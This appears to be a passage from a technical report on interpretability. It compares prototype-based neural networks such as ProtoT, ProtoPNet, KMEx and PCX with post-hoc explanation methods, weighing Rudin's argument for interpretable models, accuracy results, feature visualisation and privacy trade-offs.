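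The measures may be part of the problem. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) compares features with concepts people have labelled in photographs. Scores based on matching features to these labels clearly separate trained autoencoders from untrained and random ones.

Guide Labs, where several of PRISM's authors work, cites the result of Korznikov and colleagues as a reason to build interpretable models instead of analysing finished ones. It seeks business partners for such models, so it has a commercial interest in the comparison. Its main model, Steerling-8B, explains outputs through named concepts. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a design of this kind without prototypes. The model in that design fills in masked tokens instead of always predicting the next one, because this trains it to represent missing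 information, which helps to measure what each part of the input contributed.

PRISM's prototypes need the same random baseline as sparse autoencoders. For their gallery of prototypes, Ley and colleagues prioritised examples whose favoured tokens and retrieved passages visibly agree, so the gallery can't replace this baseline.

### The Prototype Transformer

PRISM applies its prototypes only after the encoder has finished, so they can't show how the model computed z. *Prototype Transformer* (Yordanov, Forasassi and colleagues, 2026) puts prototypes in every layer. Its model, ProtoT, uses them in place of self-attention, the step in which a transformer combines information from different positions in the text.

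Each layer has 32 prototypes, and each prototype controls a channel that carries information forward through the text.

1. At every position, the network compares the current latent point with all 32 prototypes and converts the results into shares that add up to 1. These shares determine how much the position writes to each channel.
2. Each channel keeps a weighted average of what earlier positions wrote. Older entries fade at a rate that the channel learns. If an entry keeps 87% of its weight at each step, for example, it has lost half after five tokens.
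3. A second comparison with the prototypes determines how much the current position reads from each channel.

Information can pass between positions only through these channels, so changing a prototype changes the prediction. In PRISM, by contrast, moving a prototype changes only the split between prototypes and residual. But nothing ties ProtoT's prototypes to data, because training adjusts them only to predict the next token, with no counterpart to R1 or R2 and no replacement step. After training, Yordanov and colleagues look up the sentences that activate each prototype most strongly, as one would for a neuron in any network. Ley and colleagues therefore distinguish such channels from their own prototypes, which stay close to real examples.

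The channels seem to specialise. GPT-5.1 read the ten sentences that most strongly activated each prototype and rated, from 1 to 10, how clearly one theme stood out and how many of the sentences contained it. It also counted unrelated themes. For comparison, it rated features from sparse autoencoders that the researchers had trained on a LLaMA-style transformer of similar size.

| Source of the sentences | Clarity of the main theme | Share with the main theme | Number of themes |
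|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoT prototypes | 6.52 | 7.88 | 3.86 |
| Autoencoder features with the highest variance | 5.91 | 7.86 | 4.33 |
| Autoencoder features that are active most often | 5.52 | 7.47 | 4.68 |
| Attention heads | 5.02 | 6.69 | 5.02 |
| Random sentences | 3.20 | 4.03 | 6.97 |

ProtoT's prototypes were rated slightly clearer than the autoencoder's features, but the share of sentences containing the theme was practically the same for both. The researchers rated all of ProtoT's prototypes but only 32 of the 4,096 autoencoder features in each layer. They argue that picking the features with the highest variance or frequency favours the autoencoder. This selection could equally put the autoencoder at a disadvantage, because features that are active very often are likely to be the broadest. A typical ProtoT prototype doesn't stand for a single concept either, since it has almost four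 themes in ten sentences.

ProtoT's predictions are also less accurate than those of the LLaMA-style transformer, with a perplexity of 29.5 compared with 25.8. However, its computation grows more slowly with the length of the text, and its generated text did better than the transformer's in a contest judged by a language model.

Experiments on single prototypes gave uneven results. One prototype in layer 9 responds to sentences about women and girls. In the sentence from the data that activated it most strongly, disabling writes to its channel lowered the probability of "women" by 16.6%, from 3.2% to about 2.7%. In four similar sentences written for the test, the probability changed by between −2.3% and +3.5%. Doing the same for a New Zealand prototype had a more consistent effect, lowering the probability of "Zealand" by 10% on average.

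Yordanov and colleagues trained two more models from different random starting points, and a COVID-19 prototype appeared in all three. But in one model, switching off the prototype's channel lowered the probability of "COVID" by 22% in one sentence and raised it by 27% in another. The prototype affects the prediction, but its label doesn't show whether it makes the word more or less likely.

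## Built-in prototypes compared with explanations made afterwards

Developers can explain a network's decisions without building prototypes into it, by training an ordinary network and then applying a separate explanation method. Rudin (2018) makes the best-known argument against this in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. Rudin helped develop both ProtoPNet and the earlier network of Li and colleagues, and presents ProtoPNet as an example of what image classification could use instead.

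### Rudin's argument

The argument concerns decisions that can seriously harm people, such as those about bail, parole and medical treatment. It has three premises and a conclusion.

1. A post-hoc explanation is a second model that imitates the first. If the imitation were perfect, nobody would need the first model, so in practice the explanation must be wrong for some inputs.
2. An interpretable model supplies its own explanation. In a prototype network, the prototypes and their weighted similarities are "the actual computations of the model".
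3. Interpretable models usually lose little or no accuracy.
4. High-stakes decisions should therefore use interpretable models.

Rudin suggests turning the conclusion into policy. One rule would ban deploying a black box (a model that is too complicated to understand, or that its owner keeps secret) for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performed equally well. A weaker rule would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

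### Testing a post-hoc explanation

Rudin points out that if an explanation agrees with the original model for 90% of inputs, it is wrong for the other 10%, and a user can't tell which group a particular decision belongs to. Even perfect agreement wouldn't make the explanation faithful, because two models can reach the same outputs from different features.

Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict whether a person will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to its predictions. The linear model depended on race, and ProPublica claimed that COMPAS did too, even after accounting for age and criminal history. But COMPAS seems to be nonlinear, and Rudin argues that it may not use race at all. Age and criminal history are correlated with race, so the linear model could depend on race even if COMPAS doesn't.

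This is a strong objection to explaining a model by imitating it, but many post-hoc explanations don't imitate the whole model. A researcher might claim only that one unit in a network responds to wheels and raises the score for "car". That claim can be true even though it couldn't replace the network. Researchers can test it by switching the unit off, which should lower the "car" score for photographs of cars if the claim is right.

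*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) recommends treating every description of a network's parts as a hypothesis to be tested. Researchers can test a description by predicting how strongly the part will respond to new inputs, by changing the part's activity, or by building a replacement for it. In one study the paper cites, researchers checked their account of how a network's curve detector worked by replacing the detector with simple handmade parts.

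Rudin could reply that few explanations have passed such tests. Sharkey and colleagues themselves say that researchers in this field have commonly mistaken hypotheses for conclusions. They also cite evidence that an account of how a network performs a task can be accurate on average but poor for individual inputs, which is a serious weakness if the decision concerns one defendant or patient. Another problem is that interventions can push a network into states it never reaches in normal use.

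Post-hoc explanations aren't necessarily wrong, but each one needs evidence, and so do claims about prototypes. ProtoPNet's architecture guarantees that a similarity score contributed to the decision, but not that the score measures the feature a person sees in the prototype image, such as a bird's red throat.

### The encoder before the prototypes

Rudin describes prototypes as the model's actual computations, but this is accurate only for the last few steps. The earlier steps happen in the encoder, an ordinary neural network that contains most of the weights. If the encoder has learned to detect traces of image compression, as in the experiment by Hoffmann and colleagues, those traces affect the prototype layer's output, but the prototypes don't show this.

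Rudin criticises saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that matter most to an output, because they show which parts of an image a network uses but not how it uses them. In one example, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look almost the same for a photograph of a dog. A part prototype is more informative because it adds a training case and a score for each class. But like a saliency map, it doesn't show which property of the highlighted region matters, and its heat map often comes from a post-hoc method such as prototypical relevance propagation.

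*Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (2024) argues that neither built-in nor post-hoc explanation has been fruitful, and that researchers using either approach have taken faithfulness for granted. It calls for new approaches that aim mainly for faithfulness.

That verdict seems too harsh on built-in prototypes, because even a partly transparent network allows some exact statements. For example, the abductive explanations of Soria and colleagues are sets of prototype scores that guarantee a prediction. Finding such a set takes time that grows only with the square of the explanation's length, because the steps from scores to class are simple. Finding a set of pixels with the same guarantee is generally NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. The lists of scores are often too long to read, but they correctly describe how the scores determine the class.

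### How much accuracy prototypes cost

Much of Rudin's evidence on accuracy comes from tabular data with meaningful features, not images. In predicting rearrest, a model with three rules about age, sex and previous offences was about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. In a project on New York's electrical grid, different algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Interpretability helped more than the choice of algorithm, because it let the team find and correct errors in the data.

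Rudin also expects accurate interpretable models to exist because, when many different models fit a dataset almost equally well, at least one of them is probably interpretable. Rudin calls the collection of such models the Rashomon set. The argument is plausible, but it concerns only whether an accurate interpretable model exists, and Rudin accepts that finding one may be hard. It also requires a definition of "interpretable". A network that recognises birds by their resemblance to car parts predicts accurately and has a prototype layer, but it is hardly interpretable in the intended sense.

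Rudin reports that prototype networks for images were about as accurate as the networks they came from. Later results are more mixed. Gautam and colleagues trained whole-image versions of ProtoPNet and ProtoVAE, both with ResNet34 encoders, and averaged the results over five runs.

| Data | ResNet34 without prototypes | ProtoPNet | ProtoVAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, house numbers | 92.6% | 94.4% | 93.8% |
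| QuickDraw, sketches | 86.5% | 87.8% | 85.1% |
| FashionMNIST, clothing | 92.4% | 92.4% | 92.7% |
| CelebA, faces labelled male or female | 98.5% | 98.1% | 98.6% |
| CIFAR-10, small photographs | 85.6% | 84.9% | 83.0% |
| STL-10, larger photographs | 91.8% | 88.1% | 85.6% |

All three scored 99.4% on MNIST. Over the seven datasets, ProtoPNet was on average 0.2 points less accurate than the network without prototypes, but the difference ranged from a gain of 1.8 points to a loss of 3.7 on STL-10.

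Other comparisons are just as mixed. With most encoders, MGProto was more accurate than the same encoder without prototypes, but PRISM's prototypes raised the perplexity of language models by 5% to 15%. Rudin is right that prototypes don't always reduce accuracy, but their effect on performance varies so much that developers have to measure it for their own task, as Rudin's weaker policy would require.

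### Prototypes added to a finished network

Rudin's argument relies on a clear distinction between models with built-in explanations and models explained afterwards. KMEx blurs this distinction by adding prototypes to a trained network and then using them to make its decisions.

1. Encode the training images with the finished network and run k-means separately on each class. The cluster centres become the prototypes.
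2. Remove the network's final classifier, and give each new image the class of its nearest prototype.

KMEx leaves the encoder unchanged and represents each prototype with the training image nearest to it. IDEAL, described in the section on density peaks, works in much the same way when it uses k-means.

With a ResNet34 encoder, KMEx stayed within 0.3 points of the original network's accuracy on all seven datasets. It also had no ghosted prototypes on any of them, as expected with so few clusters.

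Gautam and colleagues also compared heat maps from each prototype network with those from the original ResNet34. KMEx's maps were far more similar to the originals than ProtoPNet's were. This shows that KMEx preserves most of the original network, but not that its maps are correct. Gautam and colleagues call the similarity "faithfulness", which is misleading here because ProtoPNet has its own encoder and reaches its decisions differently, so its maps should differ from the ResNet34's.

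Gautam and colleagues say that KMEx is not strictly a post-hoc method, because it produces a new model whose predictions depend on the prototypes. This is true as long as people use the new model. If they keep the original classifier and use KMEx only to explain it, Rudin's objection applies in full. The two models could disagree often even though their accuracy is similar. On CIFAR-10, their accuracies are 85.6% and 85.3%, so they would disagree on 29% of images if they never made a mistake on the same one, though the real figure is probably much lower.

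### Typical decisions as prototypes

Prototypical Concept-based Explanations (PCX) leave the original network unchanged. In *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary*, Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2023) look for typical ways in which a network reaches a decision, rather than typical images. If two photographs contain the same things but the network relies on different ones in each, PCX would treat them as different cases.

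The method has four steps.

1. Choose a layer of the finished network and treat each of its units as a concept. To find out what a unit stands for, look at the image regions where it matters most.
2. For every training image of a class, trace the class score backwards to that layer. This gives a relevance for each concept, meaning how much it contributed to the score.
3. Fit a Gaussian mixture to the lists of relevances for each class. Each Gaussian is a prototype, and the training image nearest to its centre illustrates it.
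4. For a new image, compute the same list and its density under the predicted class. A low density marks the decision as unusual.

Subtracting the prototype's centre from a new decision's list of relevances shows what is unusual about that decision. Suppose a typical flamingo decision has relevances of 30 for feathers, 50 for red and 20 for water, and a new one has 30, 20 and 50. The differences are 0, −30 and +30, so the network relied less than usual on red and more on water. Dreyer and colleagues show a real flamingo photograph with this pattern.

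These are prototypes in a weaker sense than elsewhere in this report, because the network never uses them to make decisions. Their value depends on how well they describe those decisions. In one of several tests of this, Dreyer and colleagues fitted a prototype to each of eight related animal classes, then assigned each new image to the class whose prototype fit it best. Depending on the network, 56% to 71% of the assignments were right using relevances, compared with 25% to 42% using only the units' activity and 12.5% expected from guessing. Relevances work better because they leave out whatever the network detected but didn't use.

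Dreyer and colleagues also ran an intervention of the kind that Sharkey and colleagues recommend. They switched off the concepts most relevant to the nearest prototype, one after another, and measured how fast the class score fell. It fell only slightly faster than when they chose the concepts by activity. So although the relevances separate classes much better than activity does, they are only slightly better at identifying what a decision depends on.

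For networks trained on bird images, PCX detected unfamiliar images with an average AUROC of 98.0%, compared with 92.0% for a method that uses the network's class probabilities and 80.8% for the Mahalanobis method. For networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a simpler method based on the class scores did slightly better than PCX on average.

An advantage of PCX is that a user can investigate its mistakes. One network classified a blurry photograph of a scene as a Windsor tie, and PCX treated the decision as ordinary. Comparing the relevances showed that the network had learned to associate blur with ties, because many of the training pictures of ties were low-resolution.

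Flagging unusual decisions can miss errors that are typical of the network. For the ImageNet class "carton", the most characteristic concept was a Chinese watermark that covers many of the training pictures, so a decision that relies on the watermark would look ordinary, while one that relies on the shape of the box might look suspicious. Dreyer and colleagues therefore recommend inspecting the prototypes as well as the outliers. In doing so, they also found tigers labelled as "tiger cat" and buses labelled as "passenger car", a class meant for railway carriages.

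The next table compares the two methods with ProtoPNet.

| | ProtoPNet | KMEx | PCX |
|---|---|---|---|
| The encoder learns together with the prototypes | Yes | No | No |
| The prototypes determine the class | Yes | Yes | No |
| An existing network keeps its predictions | No | Mostly | Yes |

Whether KMEx counts as built-in depends on which row one considers essential. The second row is the important one for faithfulness, because it determines whether a prototype can be irrelevant to the decision it explains. The first row affects how well the prototypes fit the encoder, which may be one reason the prototypes that Ley and colleagues added to a finished language model accounted for less of its predictions.

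### Real examples and generated pictures

KMEx and PCX both illustrate prototypes with training images. Other post-hoc methods generate a picture by feature visualisation, which starts from an image, often random noise, and repeatedly adjusts its pixels to increase the activity of a chosen unit or the score of a chosen class. Some prototype networks also use this technique. FLINT, which Gautam and colleagues included in their comparison, displays its learned concepts this way.

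Without restrictions, the result is often noise that activates the network but has no recognisable content. Even a recognisable picture may activate different intermediate units than a photograph does, and it would then be poor evidence of how the network handles real images.

In *Prototype Generation*, Tagade and Rumbelow (2023) try to prevent this. Their method starts with an image of random pixels and adjusts it until the network assigns all classes about the same probability. It then raises the score of one class while penalising sharp differences between neighbouring pixels. At each step, it also randomly rotates, shifts and resizes the image so that the result doesn't depend on an exact arrangement of pixels.

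They compared the activity that each picture causes in every layer with the average activity for 100 photographs of the same class. The measure is a rank correlation, which is 1 if the units have the same order of activity in both cases. For ResNet-18, the generated pictures averaged 0.54, single photographs of the class 0.50, and photographs of other classes 0.41. On the three classes for which they show pictures from an older method, that method scored between 0.22 and 0.33, and theirs scored between 0.53 and 0.61.

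The generated pictures clearly improve on the older ones, but doing better than real photographs is less impressive than it sounds, because the comparison is with an average. An average can be unlike any real case, as it is for class A on the line.

Tagade and Rumbelow describe the method as independent of data. Generating a picture requires no training images, but they chose the strength of the random changes by comparing 125 settings against 100 photographs of goldfish.

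They also used the pictures to predict errors. The picture for "academic gown" prominently showed a light-skinned face, so they expected ResNet-18 to recognise gowns less reliably on people with darker skin. On photographs from the internet, the network was right 72.5% of the time for lighter-skinned people and 60% for darker-skinned people. They report using 50 photographs per group, but a score of 72.5% isn't possible with exactly 50. With groups of about this size, chance alone would produce a gap this large in about one comparison in five, so the result is suggestive at most.

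A second prediction fared better. The generated picture for "mortarboard", the flat academic cap, had a much weaker face than the one for "academic gown", so Tagade and Rumbelow expected a face to make the network mistake a cap for a gown. Accuracy on photographs of caps was 92.3% without a face and 70.5% with one, and the average probability of "academic gown" rose from 0.05 to 0.25, even though none of the photographs contained a gown. Such pictures are probably most useful for suggesting specific hypotheses like this one, which researchers can test on real photographs.

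Generated pictures can also reveal a pattern that is hard to see in real examples. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (Szokalski and Modrzejewski, 2026) applied feature visualisation to features from a sparse autoencoder trained on one layer of the diffusion model Stable Diffusion 1.5. For feature 9984, the optimised images consistently showed coloured strokes running from the top left to the bottom right. The real images that activated the feature most often had no object or texture in common, only a composition along the same diagonal.

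Szokalski and Modrzejewski write that this would not be obvious from the real images alone, but also that those images clearly share the diagonal, so it may be easy to see once one knows what to look for. The researchers judged the images by eye, and no participants tried to name the feature from either set.

The optimised images raised feature 9984's activation to 10.6, well above its normal maximum of between 3 and 4. Two raw units from the same layer reached similar multiples of their normal range, but their pictures were hard to interpret, and Szokalski and Modrzejewski dismissed them as artificial extremes. The high activation therefore can't show that the diagonal is the correct interpretation. The agreement with the real images is better evidence, and testing the feature on new images with and without a diagonal layout would be better still.

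Real examples can also mislead. Sharkey and colleagues warn that people can find a plausible theme in the top examples for an arbitrary direction in latent space, and that different datasets can suggest different meanings for the same direction. But they cite studies in which real examples helped people more than synthesised ones. Showing both kinds of picture is safer than showing only one, because people can use each to catch errors in the other.

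### Practical trade-offs

Training a prototype network takes more work than training an ordinary one. Gautam and colleagues point to ProtoPNet's three training stages and to the additional loss terms in most designs, each of which needs tuning. KMEx only has to encode the training images and cluster the resulting lists of 512 numbers, and a subset of the images would be enough for a very large dataset. Rudin accepts that interpretable models take more computing and expert time, but argues that when the stakes are high, the consequences of a flawed model outweigh this extra effort. Post-hoc methods can also require a lot of computing. The study of Stable Diffusion took about 12 hours on eight high-end processors, even though it covered only one layer and reused an existing autoencoder.

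Of the three designs in the table, only PCX guarantees that an existing network's accuracy will not change, although KMEx comes close. In tests by Gautam and colleagues, training a new ProtoPNet or ProtoVAE with the same type of encoder had effects on accuracy ranging from a loss of 6.2 points to a gain of 1.8.

Large models make both approaches harder. Sharkey and colleagues report that many attempts to train networks with interpretable internal activity have not matched the performance of ordinary networks. The largest PRISM model has 1.6 billion parameters, and its modest loss of accuracy might not stay the same at a much larger scale. Post-hoc methods can start from an existing large model, but testing a claim by intervention usually requires running the model once for every part, which can take an impractical amount of computation. Researchers can use approximations that need less computation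 to select the parts worth testing properly.

Built-in prototypes have a clear advantage when a user wants to correct the model. Deleting a KMEx prototype immediately changes which prototype is nearest for some images, and Colamonaco and colleagues improved a model by deleting prototypes with the wrong concept names. Deleting a PCX prototype changes only the description of the network. Someone who discovers the watermark in the carton class still has to change the training data or the weights. Tagade and Rumbelow propose retraining the gown classifier with more varied photographs. Direct editing doesn't require prototypes, however. Sharkey and colleagues cite a case in which researchers edited a trained language model based on an interpretation and got the changes they predicted.

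Deleting a prototype can also do harm, because one that looks odd may represent a rare but genuine case. Rare cases are the hardest to represent. Using PCX on the carton class, Dreyer and colleagues found a group of images of cartons with cats inside, where the network used the cat as evidence for the carton. These images were outliers when there were few prototypes, and they got their own prototype only when the researchers allowed more.

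Adding prototypes leaves fewer images for each, and Dreyer and colleagues acknowledge that estimates of a Gaussian's spread become unstable with little data. A full covariance matrix for 512 concepts has 131,328 separate entries, while the bird dataset has about 30 training images per species. The spread mattered little for detecting unfamiliar images. Using only the distance to the nearest centre lowered the average AUROC on birds from 98.0% to 97.1%. Describing a rare type of decision accurately is harder, and a handful of images may only be enough to flag it as unusual.

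Privacy is a concern for any method that displays training images, as ProtoPNet, KMEx and PCX all do, whether its prototypes are built in or not. Showing photographs of wild birds is harmless, but a prototype in a medical network could be part of a patient's scan, visible to everyone who uses the system. Rudin suggests that interpretable models could make privacy problems easier to detect and avoid. A displayed scan is easier to notice than one hidden in a network's weights, but displaying it exposes the patient. A generated picture avoids showing any one person's record directly, though it could still reproduce details from the training data.
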